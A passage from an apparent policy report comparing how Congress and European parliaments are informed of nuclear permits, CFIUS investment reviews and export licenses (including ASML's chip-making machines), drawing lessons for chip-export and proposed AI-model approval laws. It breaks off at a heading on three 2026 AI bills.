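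Officials gave contradictory reasons for their silence. They told one committee aide that they had no duty to report because the United States was not negotiating with Saudi Arabia. In September 2019, an assistant secretary of state told a hearing that he could not discuss details because negotiations were ongoing. The act does not define "negotiations", so officials could claim that none were taking place.

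GAO said it could not determine whether the agencies had kept the committees fully informed, because the agencies had given it so little information. It did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Some former congressional staff told GAO that the law's wording was open to broad interpretation. Most of the staff it interviewed remembered better cooperation under earlier administrations, though one did not.

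GAO recommended regular briefings and suggested that Congress require them in the act, perhaps quarterly. The State Department agreed to the briefings. According to GAO, by July 2021 its officials were contacting committee staff every quarter and briefings took place every several months. This was an improvement, but a later administration could drop the practice, as the Energy Department had stopped publishing permits. Congress does not seem to have followed GAO's suggestion, because Kerr and Nikitin still described the duty in its 2008 wording in September 2026.

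### The reports Congress receives

A reporting law already covered the Saudi permits when Perry signed them. Under a 2015 defense act, the Energy Department must report on Part 810 applications each year, when the president sends Congress the budget. The law, as published on FindLaw, requires the number of applications, how long each took and how many the department granted, but not the names of the countries or companies. The report could have counted the seven Saudi permits correctly without anyone noticing them, much as BIS's yearly total includes chip licenses for China without identifying them.

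The same law is much stricter for China and Russia. The department must describe every permit and state whether any agency objected or asked for conditions. For the most sensitive technologies, it must notify ten congressional committees at least 14 days before it grants a permit. The secretary can skip the wait only for an imminent radiological hazard, and must certify the hazard to the committees within seven days. This exception is far narrower than the one in the arms-sale law, which applies to an "emergency" but does not define the term.

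The law also has a rule on diversion that applies to every country. The Director of National Intelligence must tell the committees within 30 days of finding credible intelligence that someone has diverted American nuclear technology to an unauthorized country or a military program. A similar rule for chips could have brought Megaspeed to Congress's attention without a news story, if the intelligence agencies had found the evidence credible.

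After the Saudi case, Congress considered extending the detailed reports. On the day of Kaine's speech, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to require periodic reports on Part 810 permits. But Counsel Stack's *Interagency review of applications*, which lists the amendments to the 2015 law through 2022, includes no such change. In December 2021 Congress loosened the law by requiring the detailed reports on China and Russia once a year instead of every 90 days. It left the 14-day notice in place.

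Congress has added two other reporting duties. The defense act for fiscal 2020 requires a special report before the president can submit certain 123 agreements, and Saudi Arabia became a test of that requirement in 2026. A July 2024 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to notify committees when it issues certain export licenses, according to Counsel Stack. That law concerns the commission's own licenses, but the Energy Department grants the permits at issue in the Saudi case.

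Some evidence suggests that the Energy Department has complied with the yearly reporting duty. It posted one report in April 2020 (Department of Energy, 2020), and the file name of another dates its signature to February 12, 2021 (Department of Energy, 2021). The department also has a page for the *Annual Report on Part 810 Processing*. This evidence doesn't show that every report arrived on time, and a report could have been on time without mentioning Saudi Arabia.

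### The 2026 agreement

The fiscal 2020 defense act requires a report on any proposed nuclear cooperation agreement, or 123 agreement, with a country that has not adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors more information and access to more sites. In the report, the president must tell four committees how the 123 agreement would serve national security. The president must then wait at least 90 days before sending Congress the required risk assessment, and the 123 agreement can't go to Congress without that assessment.

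The administration sent that report, and it leaked. On February 19, 2026, *US removing guardrails from proposed Saudi nuclear deal, document says* (Gardner and Landay, 2026) described a copy that Reuters had seen, which showed that the administration was pursuing an agreement without safeguards the United States had long sought. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that also obtained a copy, said the report failed to make a compelling case that the agreement would not increase the risk of proliferation.

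U.S. and Saudi officials signed the agreement on July 20 and 22, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. It reached Congress on August 24 as a classified document (Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*). The committees therefore had at least six months' warning, about twice what the law requires. In 2018, when the government only had to keep them "fully and currently informed", some committee staff had a few days' warning of formal talks.

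Congress may not have a complete picture of the deal, and the public certainly doesn't. The administration has since declassified the agreement itself, but not two side letters, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). The agreement could let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium to just under 20 percent, which is above the 3 to 5 percent that power reactors generally use but below the level needed for weapons. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published by a think tank on the Gulf states, says that enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study. Trump has insisted that the deal will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords and normalizes relations with Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, so Congress is reviewing terms that differ from the president's description.

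The review period should end in December. Ninety calendar days from August 24 would have ended on November 22, but the act does not count days when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days under a resolution passed by both. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later in December, so either some autumn days did not count or the governments had other steps to complete. If Congress adjourns for the last time before the 90 days end, the count starts again in January, under Democratic majorities.

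Even if the agreement takes effect first, the new Congress can use its control of spending. Through fiscal 2025, Congress limited the use of certain funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia unless the kingdom accepted the safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. As of December 3, no resolution against the agreement had become law.

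### What a chip law could borrow

The Energy Department customarily published permits until companies asked for secrecy and the department agreed. Chip licenses are already secret by statute, but committees could lose information in the same way if BIS let exporters decide what counts as confidential. A chip law should therefore require BIS to always tell the committees the seller, buyer, country, chip model, number of chips and date of the decision, even if the exporter claims these are confidential. The country, model and number could also be public, as the equivalent facts usually are for arms licenses.

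A deadline in the law helps, but BIS missed the one for its yearly report. The Saudi report worked better because the administration had to complete it before submitting its agreement. The AI OVERWATCH Act would use the same incentive for chip sales. The act could also copy the nuclear rule on adjournments, so that an administration could not let the review period run out over the winter recess. That rule would need a small change, because it still counts the days of a recess in which the chambers hold brief formal sessions every few days.

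The 14-day notice for China and Russia is the easiest rule to copy. Congress requires advance notice, including any agency's objections, before an American company shares sensitive nuclear know-how with a Chinese buyer. Congress received no such notice before BIS approved 150,000 H200s for Tencent.

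## Foreign investment reviews: a notice to Congress on each closed case

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of executive departments, reviews foreign companies' purchases of American ones for risks to national security. It sends congressional leaders a signed notice about each deal without their having to ask, but only after it has cleared the deal, when Congress can do little about it.

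### How CFIUS handles a deal

The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS. Its members include Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, the four departments that review chip licenses. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat from each deal but has no vote.

Suppose a foreign fund wants to buy an American chip designer. The companies file a description of the deal with CFIUS, which has 45 days to review it and can add an investigation of up to 45 more days. For simpler deals, they can instead file a declaration of about five pages, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. Most filings are voluntary, but they are mandatory for some investments in companies with "critical technologies", a category based partly on the export control lists.

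CFIUS can clear the deal, clear it with conditions, or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. The conditions resemble those on a chip license. CFIUS says the conditions it set in 2025 included limits on sharing technical information and guarantees of supply to the US government. A cleared deal has a "safe harbor", which means the government will not review it again unless, for example, the companies misled CFIUS or broke the conditions.

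Like a license file, a CFIUS file contains a company's commercial secrets, an intelligence assessment of the buyer and the views of several departments. CFIUS also treats the existence of a filing as confidential, although companies often announce large deals themselves.

### What Congress must be told

Section 721 of the Defense Production Act requires CFIUS to send Congress a certified notice when it clears a deal after a review, and a certified report when it clears one after an investigation. Each must describe what CFIUS did and certify that it fully considered all relevant security factors. The Treasury Secretary and the head of the department that led the case both sign it. They can delegate signing only to officials ranked assistant secretary or higher.

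Eight members of Congress receive every notice: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees. The leaders of any committee that oversees the lead department receive it too. If the deal involves critical infrastructure, such as a port or a power grid, the senators and representative for the place where the American company is based also receive it.

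In 2025, CFIUS cleared 92 declarations and roughly 140 full filings, so it probably owed Congress about 230 notices and reports. That is slightly more than the high estimate of 210 chip notices a year under the AI OVERWATCH Act. CFIUS manages this volume partly by sending the documents in monthly batches.

The notices contain little to alarm a reader, because each must state that there are "no unresolved national security concerns". If the companies abandon a deal because CFIUS objects, CFIUS cannot truthfully make that statement, and the law does not seem to require a notice. The law also does not require a notice for a deal sent to the president. When departments disagree about what to recommend, the minority must justify its position in writing, but nobody has to send that document to Congress.

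Once CFIUS closes a case, it must send the intelligence committees a more useful document, the analysis by the Director of National Intelligence. The director may skip the full analysis in some cases, for instance if the agencies have analyzed the same buyer in the previous 12 months.

Any member entitled to the notices can also request a briefing, classified if necessary, on a closed case or on whether a company is keeping to its conditions. The law gives no right to a briefing on an open case.

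### A weaker right than for chip licenses

The confidentiality clause forbids officials to publish anything that companies file and exempts those filings from the Freedom of Information Act. It allows officials to give the information to Congress or an authorized committee but, unlike section 1761(h) of ECRA, does not require them to.

Members and staff must keep the information as secret as CFIUS does. Information that could be linked to a particular company can go only to a committee that promises confidentiality, unless the company agrees otherwise. A committee cannot vote to publish the information, as a full committee can with chip license data.

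### Dubai Ports World and the laws that followed

Congress created the notices after a dispute over ports. DP World, a state-owned company from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to buy the British company P&O, which ran terminals at six major American ports. CFIUS cleared the purchase in January 2006 after a 30-day review, without opening the longer investigation. Most members of Congress learned of it from the press in February.

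President Bush defended the deal and threatened to veto any bill against it. On March 8 the House Appropriations Committee voted 62 to 2 to block it, and the next day DP World said it would give up the American terminals. Until then, CFIUS had often worked "in relative obscurity", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020).

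The administration had no duty to report the deal to Congress. The law at the time required a report only when the president made a decision, and CFIUS had cleared this deal without sending it to the president.

The House considered a reform bill that summer, *H. R. 5337* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2006), but the two chambers did not agree on a text until 2007, after the House had passed a new bill by 423 votes to 0. Congress changed the rules again with *The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2018) and once more in January 2021. The table relies mainly on the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*.

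| Year | What Congress gained | What Congress lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | A written explanation when the president acts against a deal | |
| 1992 | The same explanation when the president decides not to act | |
| 2007 | Notices on cleared deals, briefings and a yearly report | The president's written explanation |
| 2018 | Intelligence analyses, a fuller yearly report, and yearly testimony until August 2025 | The factors that decided each case |
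| 2021 | Notices on deals cleared by declaration | |

The duties grew in number, but some became less informative. Between 2007 and 2018, each notice had to identify the "determinative factors" in the case. Now officials only have to certify that they considered all relevant factors, which would be true of almost any decision. The yearly testimony has also lapsed, and Counsel Stack lists no later amendment extending it.

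### A chip deal that Trump reversed

On January 2, 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to sell a chip business it had bought from the American company Emcore. HieFo had paid only about $3 million. The Treasury said the deal could give HieFo access to Emcore's know-how and divert its indium phosphide chips, which are used in optical communications, away from the United States.

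| Date | What happened | What the law required Congress to be told |
|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2024 | HieFo completed the purchase | Nothing |
| 2025 | CFIUS reviewed the deal | Nothing while the case was open |
| January 2, 2026 | Trump ordered the sale | The decision, through a public announcement |
| By July 31, 2026 | Yearly report due in Congress | CFIUS's recommendation, in the classified version |
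| August 7, 2026 | Public version released | Nothing more; it counts the order without naming the companies |

CFIUS may have told some members earlier, but it had no duty to. It did not owe them a certified report even after Trump's decision, because the case had gone to the president. The 1992 rule would have required Trump to send both chambers a detailed written explanation immediately. Under current law, the classified report could come almost seven months after the order, and any member who wanted CFIUS's reasoning sooner had to ask for a briefing.

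### One report in two versions

The yearly report goes to the chair and ranking member of the responsible committee in each chamber. It must list every filing, with basic information about the companies, the outcome and any conditions. Parts can be classified, but CFIUS must also publish an unclassified version. BIS does not have to do this for its report on blacklisted companies.

The latest public version covers 2025, when CFIUS handled 347 filings.

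| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Full filings | 207 |
| Declarations | 140 |
| Investigations | 114 |
| Full filings withdrawn | 61 |
| of which the companies filed again | 51 |
| Deals cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Presidential orders against a deal | 2 |
| Full filings for makers of semiconductors and other electronic components | 17 (4 in 2024) |

The public version shows which countries and industries the filings came from, how long CFIUS took, and what kinds of conditions it set. It also shows that presidents rarely intervene, having done so nine times in 2,263 full filings since 2016. In most of the 61 withdrawals, CFIUS had told the companies that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. The seven deals that companies dropped because they could not resolve the risk with CFIUS are therefore a better measure of its influence than the two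 orders.

But the public version doesn't name any deals. It gives countries and detailed industries in separate tables, so a reader can't tell whether any of the 17 semiconductor filings involved Chinese buyers. A reader also can't tell how many deals the 17 represent, because CFIUS counts a deal again each time the companies refile. Refiling also distorts the ranking of countries. Chinese investors made the most full filings, with 33, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals.

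The law also requires an assessment of whether any country has a coordinated strategy to buy American critical technology companies, which is probably the question that matters most to Congress. The public version says only that a meaningful summary "cannot be provided on an unclassified basis". The intelligence agencies examined 166 filings for this assessment, eight of them from Chinese buyers.

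### Late, thin, and the case for both

CFIUS (2026) released the public version on August 7, a week after the deadline for giving Congress the full report. The previous year's public version appeared on August 6, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains that Congress gets the report first, so these dates don't show that it received either report late. The law sets no deadline for the public version, which has sometimes taken much longer. The public versions for 2016 and 2017 came out together in November 2019.

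Even if the yearly report is on time, a deal that CFIUS cleared in early January 2025 might not appear in it until July 2026, almost 19 months later. The monthly notices are the only routine way for Congress to learn about individual deals sooner.

The public figures seem more useful to investors than to legislators. HSF Kramer recommends them to companies planning deals. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* promises more "efficiency and transparency", but the report itself mostly discusses speed and "customer service" for companies.

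However, CFIUS has a good reason to protect companies' names. It depends on voluntary filings, and companies that expected publicity might not file. CFIUS would then have to find more deals itself, which is hard. In 2025 it identified thousands of deals that companies might have needed to report, looked into 90 and requested filings for nine. The risk of losing filings justifies leaving names out of the public version, but not the lack of detail in the notices to Congress, since members have to keep what they learn confidential.

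### Useful notices at the wrong time

CFIUS's notices are untimely by design. CFIUS officially notifies Congress of a deal only after it closes the case, and the safe harbor makes a cleared deal harder to reopen than a chip license, which BIS can revoke. Members who want to influence a deal must rely on company announcements and the press, as they did with DP World. Some members also pass on what they hear to CFIUS, which lists "congressional notifications" among its sources for deals that companies have not reported.

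Each notice covers a particular deal, so it is more specific than anything Congress automatically receives about Alibaba's or Tencent's chips. The notices give little explanation, and members have to get the reasons from a briefing or, if they sit on the intelligence committees, from the threat analysis.

There is little sign that the notices have changed any decision. Congress stopped DP World's purchase of the American terminals before the notices existed, and it passed the 2007 law in reaction to what it had not been told. A private briefing may have led CFIUS to enforce a condition more strictly, but outsiders would not know.

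The same kind of notice would be more useful for chips, because months can pass between an approval and the last shipment. If BIS had been required to send Congress a monthly notice on each approval, the committees would have known about Tencent's H200s by mid-June 2026, while BIS could still have revoked the license.

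## European parliaments: ASML's licenses and the reporting of arms exports

Every month the Dutch government updates public lists of its export licenses for weapons and dual-use goods, which Congress has no equivalent of. But since September 2023 it has excluded from its public figures most sales to China by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced chip-making machines. The Dutch parliament relies on the same figures, so it knows much more about, for example, radar sets for Egypt than about the machines that determine how many AI chips China can make.

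### Which machines need a license

ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and no other company makes them. The Netherlands has not licensed their export to China. Chinese factories instead use ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can print fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times.

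EUV machines have always needed an export license, but the more advanced DUV machines have needed one only since September 2023, when the Netherlands, under pressure from the United States, put them on a national control list. According to the preface to the Dutch government's *Dutch Export Policy on Strategic Goods in 2023* (2025), one purpose of the measure was "to better monitor access to this advanced technology."

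A year later, the Dutch government extended its export controls to more DUV machines (*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would now apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for licenses to export two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. This also put the license files out of reach of congressional committees, which can request only what BIS holds.

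The Dutch customs service issues the licenses on behalf of the trade minister, and the foreign ministry decides the politically sensitive ones. The policy is officially neutral between countries, so officials judge each application for China separately, with no presumption of refusal.

### What parliament hears about weapons

The Dutch government has sent the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, a yearly report on export controls since 1998, and a committee debates it with the minister. The report covering 2024 is titled *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*.

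Since 2012 the government has also had to write to the Tweede Kamer within two weeks of licensing the permanent export of a complete military system worth more than €2 million, unless it is going to the EU, NATO, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. Members had pushed the threshold down to €2 million with a motion in December 2011. The threshold is far lower than the American ones for arms sales, but unlike Congress, which hears before the sale, the Tweede Kamer does not find out until after the approval.

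The rule produced three letters in 2024, about radar and command systems for Egypt, radar and fire-control systems for Singapore, and communication systems for Malaysia. That is few enough for members to read closely, and each letter comes with an explanation.

The rule has also given members a standard to hold ministers to. On November 26, 2024, the day of the committee's yearly debate, the investigative news site Follow the Money reported on licenses that it said the government should have disclosed to the house. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, had to account for them in a letter on December 18. In March 2026, a Socialist member, Sarah Dobbe, asked why several ministers had licensed arms for the United Arab Emirates despite an agreement with the house to presume refusal (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dobbe (SP)* (2026)). Journalists found both cases, but the complaints had force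 because the government had made specific promises.

### What the dual-use figures leave out

No such letter exists for dual-use goods, the category that includes chip-making machines. Members have the monthly list and the totals in the yearly report.

| Dutch dual-use licenses, 2024 | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licenses | 611 | €352 million |
| Global licenses | 186 | €32.8 billion |
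| Transfers within the EU | 53 | €1.1 billion |
| Licenses for goods not normally controlled | 5 | €7 million |
| Total | 855 | €34.3 billion |

A global license covers many shipments, often to several countries, and sometimes the exporter checks the buyers itself under a compliance program that the government has approved. The government can't divide the value of a global license among its destinations, so the report's map of licenses by country shows only individual licenses, which make up about 1 percent of the total value.

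The Dutch government's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), the letter that accompanied the report to parliament, described a slight rise in the number of dual-use licenses. But the report itself shows a fall from 898 to 855, although the value of the licenses rose by more than half.

The report also ranks countries by actual exports, and this ranking includes shipments under global licenses. China came sixth in 2024, with €250 million, behind South Korea, the United States, Taiwan, Britain and Switzerland. ASML alone sold more than $7 billion of equipment to China that year.

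Some of ASML's machines need no license, so the two figures would differ anyway. But most of the gap exists because the government decided, when it created its national list in September 2023, to leave machines on that list out of its public figures. Reuters reported this on January 17, 2025, and the foreign ministry confirmed it in writing. China had also ranked sixth in the report for 2023, with €253 million. Reuters calculated that China would have ranked first if the government had counted ASML's dual-use sales.

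### The government's reason

The EU's dual-use regulation requires governments to disclose licenses for goods on the EU's common list, such as EUV machines, but in the ministry's view that duty does not extend to goods on a purely national list. The ministry also said that figures published voluntarily would be "easily traced back to specific companies" and would reveal sensitive business data.

Detailed reporting carries a real commercial risk because the national list covers few exporters and very expensive goods. A rival such as Nikon could learn what ASML charged from one line giving a country, a machine and a value, and a Chinese customer could learn what its competitors were buying.

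But only ASML makes EUV machines, so licenses for them are even easier to trace to the company, and the government discloses those because EU law requires it to. ASML also publishes its total sales to China every year, without breaking them down by type of machine, so the government could publish a yearly total for China that revealed little more. The objection is to publication, so it does not explain why a committee could not see the figures in confidence.

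Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX, which monitors arms exports, told Reuters that more secrecy was "in nobody's interest".

The report for 2024, which reached parliament five months after the Reuters story, mentions the omission. One sentence in the chapter on transparency says that the national rules impose no reporting duty like the one in the EU regulation. The table that ranks China sixth comes 15 pages later and has no such note, so a member who looked up only the table would be misled.

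The ministry then added to the confusion. In June 2025 the current affairs program Nieuwsuur asked whether the public list of dual-use licenses was complete for China, and the ministry replied that it was, according to correspondence the program published (Nieuwsuur, 2025). Either the government had started to include the machines without announcing it, or the ministry meant only that the list was complete for goods on the EU list. The second seems more likely.

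Nieuwsuur got several figures that are not in the yearly report. The ministry had granted 740 dual-use licenses for China in the five years to October 2025, and 41 companies held 55 active global licenses for China. The ministry's figures for China included Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and therefore TSMC, one of ASML's largest customers. Readers can therefore infer little from the 740 about licenses for the mainland. The ministry would not give the number of refusals.

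### Half of the gap may have closed

In November 2025 the legal reason became much weaker. The European Commission had added many chip-making machines to the EU's common list, so the Netherlands had to remove them from its own. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed them and converted existing licenses for them into licenses under the EU regulation.

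The more precise class of DUV machines moved to the EU list. The class that did not move aligns each new layer with an error of between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometers. The rule does not include model names, but this class appears to consist of the 1970i and 1980i.

| ASML machine | Dutch license needed since | List, from November 15, 2025 | Duty to disclose, on the ministry's own reading |
|---|---|---|---|
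| EUV | Before 2023 | EU | Yes |
| DUV, 2000i and later | September 2023 | EU (national before) | Yes, since the move |
| DUV, 1970i and 1980i | September 2024 | National | No |

The rule does not specify whether the public figures would change, and the ministry has apparently not clarified this publicly since. A member could find out by asking whether licenses for the 2000i now appear in the monthly list.

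### Questions, answers and closed briefings

Members of the Tweede Kamer often ask about ASML. The government answered five sets of written questions about the company in 2024 alone, but it disclosed little about licenses.

The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024) is typical. After the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported in January 2024 that the government had revoked ASML licenses for China, Zeedijk asked whether this was true, why the government had done it, and whether Washington had requested it. The minister replied that the cabinet does not comment on individual licenses or on talks with allies, but gave rough volumes that did not identify a customer. The government expected 24 applications at first under the 2023 rule and 20 a year after that, and it had granted "a few" licenses for China.

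Foreign legislators have tried to get the same information directly from ASML. In November 2024 the US House select committee on China asked the company for data on its sales in China. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024) records the Dutch government's position that ASML could decide whether to answer. The committee might thus have learned more about Dutch exports than members of the Dutch parliament knew.

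The house has also met in private. In November 2022, when Washington was pressing the Netherlands to restrict ASML, the trade committee asked for a letter to prepare for confidential briefings on December 1 and 8. The Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022) had a confidential annex that only members could read, at the house's information desk. According to the public part, officials judge chip technology by asking whether an export could contribute to unwanted military use, and whether it would create strategic dependence or weaken the Dutch technological lead. The cabinet had adopted these criteria in December 2020 and told the house in confidence the same day.

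The members therefore learned about the policy almost three years before the DUV rule took effect. There is no public evidence that they have received a confidential list of the licenses granted under the rule.

Little had changed by 2026. In June, Bloomberg reported that American officials had told ASML they were concerned that China might have an EUV machine. A Dutch MP asked whether the cabinet had known of the allegation and whether Washington had shared any evidence. The cabinet replied that there was no reason for enforcement action at that time and that it would not discuss companies or other countries "in public", which leaves room for a closed briefing (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026).

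The United States may decide part of this policy. Its proposed MATCH Act would press allies to refuse licenses by default for chip-making equipment going to China, and would let the United States impose its own limits if they did not. The Dutch cabinet told the house in May that it opposed the bill's reach into other countries (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026)). A third of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from China. Members must still judge what the bill would cost without official figures on how much of that revenue came from licensed machines.

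### The EU's yearly report

The EU regulation of 2021 requires the Commission to send the European Parliament and the member governments a public report every year. The report covers the number and value of licenses, by type of goods and destination, as well as refusals. National authorities supply the data and may protect commercial and security secrets. The Commission issued guidelines for collecting the data in January 2024.

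The first report under these rules, the European Commission's *on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), came out in January 2025 with license data for 2022. The latest, the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), came out on June 25, 2026, with data for 2024, so a license granted in January 2024 was almost two and a half years old by then.

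Governments authorized €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, up from €71 billion. They refused 487 transactions worth about €200 million (Mulassano (2026)), less than 0.3 percent of the value they authorized. China was the largest destination, with 25 percent of the value, ahead of the United States with 21 percent (European Commission (2026)).

That ranking contrasts strangely with the Dutch one, in which China comes sixth, because the two measure different things. The Dutch table counts actual exports and omits goods on the national list. The EU ranking counts only individual and general authorizations, leaving out the global licenses that account for about 96 percent of the value of Dutch licenses. A legislator cannot learn from either ranking how much chip-making equipment went to China.

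The change of lists should improve the EU figures, but slowly. The first full year with the better DUV machines on the EU list is 2026, and if the Commission keeps its present pace, its report on that year will appear in mid-2028. By then the machines it covers will have been making chips for up to two and a half years.

### Britain: frequent figures, open licenses

Britain's Department for Business and Trade publishes quarterly statistics on export licenses for weapons and dual-use goods. For each destination, the statistics show how many licenses officials granted, refused and revoked, and what kinds of goods the licenses covered. They do not name the exporter or the buyer.

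The figures work best for standard licenses, each of which has a value and covers a fixed quantity of goods for a named recipient. An open license lets an exporter make any number of shipments of certain goods to certain places, so officials have no value to report. Any company that registers and meets the conditions can export under an open general license without applying.

In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 of roughly 350 licenses for arms exports to Israel but exempted parts for the international F-35 fighter program. Many of those parts are exported under an open general license, so Parliament could not learn from the export statistics how much trade the exemption protected.

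Like BIS's figures on H200s, the statistics record what was licensed rather than what was delivered, and a British member of Parliament has no official series of deliveries to compare with the licenses.

Select committees, the cross-party groups of members that examine each department, are supposed to interpret the figures. From 1999, the defense, foreign affairs, development and trade committees did this jointly, as what became the Committees on Arms Export Controls. The arrangement brought in a lot of expertise but made agreement difficult. In 2016 the trade and development committees called for a halt to sales of arms that Saudi Arabia could use in Yemen, and the foreign affairs committee disagreed in a separate report.

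The joint arrangement ended in early 2024, and the Business and Trade Committee took over. After that year's election, the committee created a subcommittee on economic security, arms and export controls. A single committee can summon a minister and agree on a report more easily than a joint one, and this one already oversees the department that issues the licenses. But its members focus more on business than on war, and they must divide their time between export controls and other work.

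The best documented effect of this scrutiny was on public debate. In July 2013 the joint committees' report drew attention to licenses, issued in January 2012, for two chemicals that Syria could have used to make nerve gas. The government had revoked them in the summer of 2012 and said that none of the chemicals had been shipped. After the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the licenses became front-page news, and the government disclosed earlier ones, from 2004 to 2010. The report came too late to have caused the revocation, but it forced ministers to explain licenses going back to 2004.

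### Germany: an answer after the decision

In Germany, a cabinet committee called the Federal Security Council decides on the most important arms exports in secret. In 2011 the press reported that the council had approved the sale of 200 Leopard tanks to Saudi Arabia. Three Green members of the Bundestag, Hans-Christian Ströbele, Katja Keul and Claudia Roth, asked the government about the sale and sued when it refused to answer.

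On October 21, 2014, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court partly agreed with members of the Bundestag who had sought information about arms exports. When a member asks, the government must say whether the Federal Security Council has approved a particular export of war weapons. If it has, the government must also give the type and number of weapons, the country, the German companies involved and the total value of the deal. The court concluded that disclosing these basic facts would not harm the companies' interest in secrecy enough to justify withholding them.

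The court ruled that the government need not give reasons, describe the council's discussions, or say anything about an application it is still considering. It also need not disclose preliminary inquiries, in which a company asks, before signing a contract, whether it could expect a license. The court reasoned that the constitution gives the government the power to license war weapons, so the Bundestag may check a decision afterward but has no right to take part in it.

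Companies often make the commercial decision after getting the preliminary answer. By the time a member of parliament can ask about the license, a German shipyard may have spent years building, relying on an informal yes.

Since 2014 the government has gone further than the judgment requires by telling the Bundestag of the council's final approvals within about two weeks, without waiting for a question. The notices are short, but they give the goods, quantity, company and country.

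In December 2021, Angela Merkel's outgoing government informed the Bundestag that in its last days it had approved the export of three frigates and 16 air-defense systems to Egypt. The notice started a public debate about what the new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had known and agreed to, since he had sat on the Federal Security Council as Merkel's finance minister. The notice did not stop the sale, and the stricter export law that Scholz's coalition had promised never passed.

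Neither the judgment nor the notices would help parliament much in learning about compute exports. They concern weapons that the council decides on, while a separate agency licenses most dual-use goods. A member can ask for figures on dual-use goods, but the court's list of facts the government must disclose was designed for weapons such as tanks.

### Sweden: members who know beforehand

Sweden is the only one of these countries where legislators see difficult cases before they are decided. Its Inspectorate of Strategic Products, an independent agency, licenses arms and dual-use exports. The agency consults the Export Control Council, whose members come from the parties in parliament, before deciding a difficult or important case. Council members can read the file, question officials and give their opinion.

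The head of the inspectorate chairs the council and chooses which cases it discusses. The inspectorate does not have to follow the council's advice, though ignoring a council that included every party would be awkward. If a case raises a new question of principle, the inspectorate can pass it to the government.

Swedish secrecy law makes it a crime for the members to reveal what they learn. A member who objected to a license can't tell their own party's spokesperson why, or use facts from the file to criticize the sale in parliament, even when the government defends it. The public gets a yearly report that, unlike the British statistics, gives the value of actual arms deliveries as well as licenses.

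There is no documented case of the council's advice changing a decision, but, as with holds on American arms sales, outsiders probably would not know if it had. The best-known Swedish arms scandal became public through the press rather than the council. In March 2012 Swedish Radio reported that the state's defense research agency had secretly helped plan a missile factory in Saudi Arabia, and the defense minister, Sten Tolgfors, resigned within the month.

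The council is also more open than the other systems to the objection that parties which have advised privately on a sale may find it harder to criticize later. The opposition hears about sales early but gives up some of its freedom to attack them, which gives the government some protection.

### One machine in four systems

The differences are easiest to see if all four governments are considering a license to export the same €50 million chip-making machine to a factory in China.

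| Country | What members would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | If the machine is on the EU list, an entry in the public figures; if it is on the national list, probably nothing | Within a month or two of the license |
| Britain | Country, type of goods and value, but not the buyer | Some months after the license |
| Germany | Probably only totals, and only if a member asks | After the license |
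| Sweden | Possibly the whole file, if the inspectorate brings the case to the council | Before the decision |

The Swedish council could in principle influence the sale, but its members could never explain what they had done. British members of parliament would not know which factory was buying the machine, although they could raise the sale in public.

The Dutch government could tell its parliament much more without publishing anything. It already gives members confidential annexes about weapons for Ukraine, and it did so for chip policy in 2022. A similar annex every three months could list each license for a chip-making machine, with the model, buyer and conditions. The government expected 20 applications a year under its 2023 rule, which would mean about five entries per annex. Later additions to the list of controlled equipment have probably raised that number, but even 20 entries would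 fit on two pages.

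## Proposed approval of AI models: what Congress would be told

Congress wrote many of its reporting rules for weapons, nuclear exports and foreign investment after officials had been approving deals for years, often after a dispute. It could write the rules for AI models before approvals begin, because no federal official has to approve a model yet. Three bills from 2026 would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, which already licenses chip exports, and let the government stop a dangerous model.

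### Three bills and where they stand

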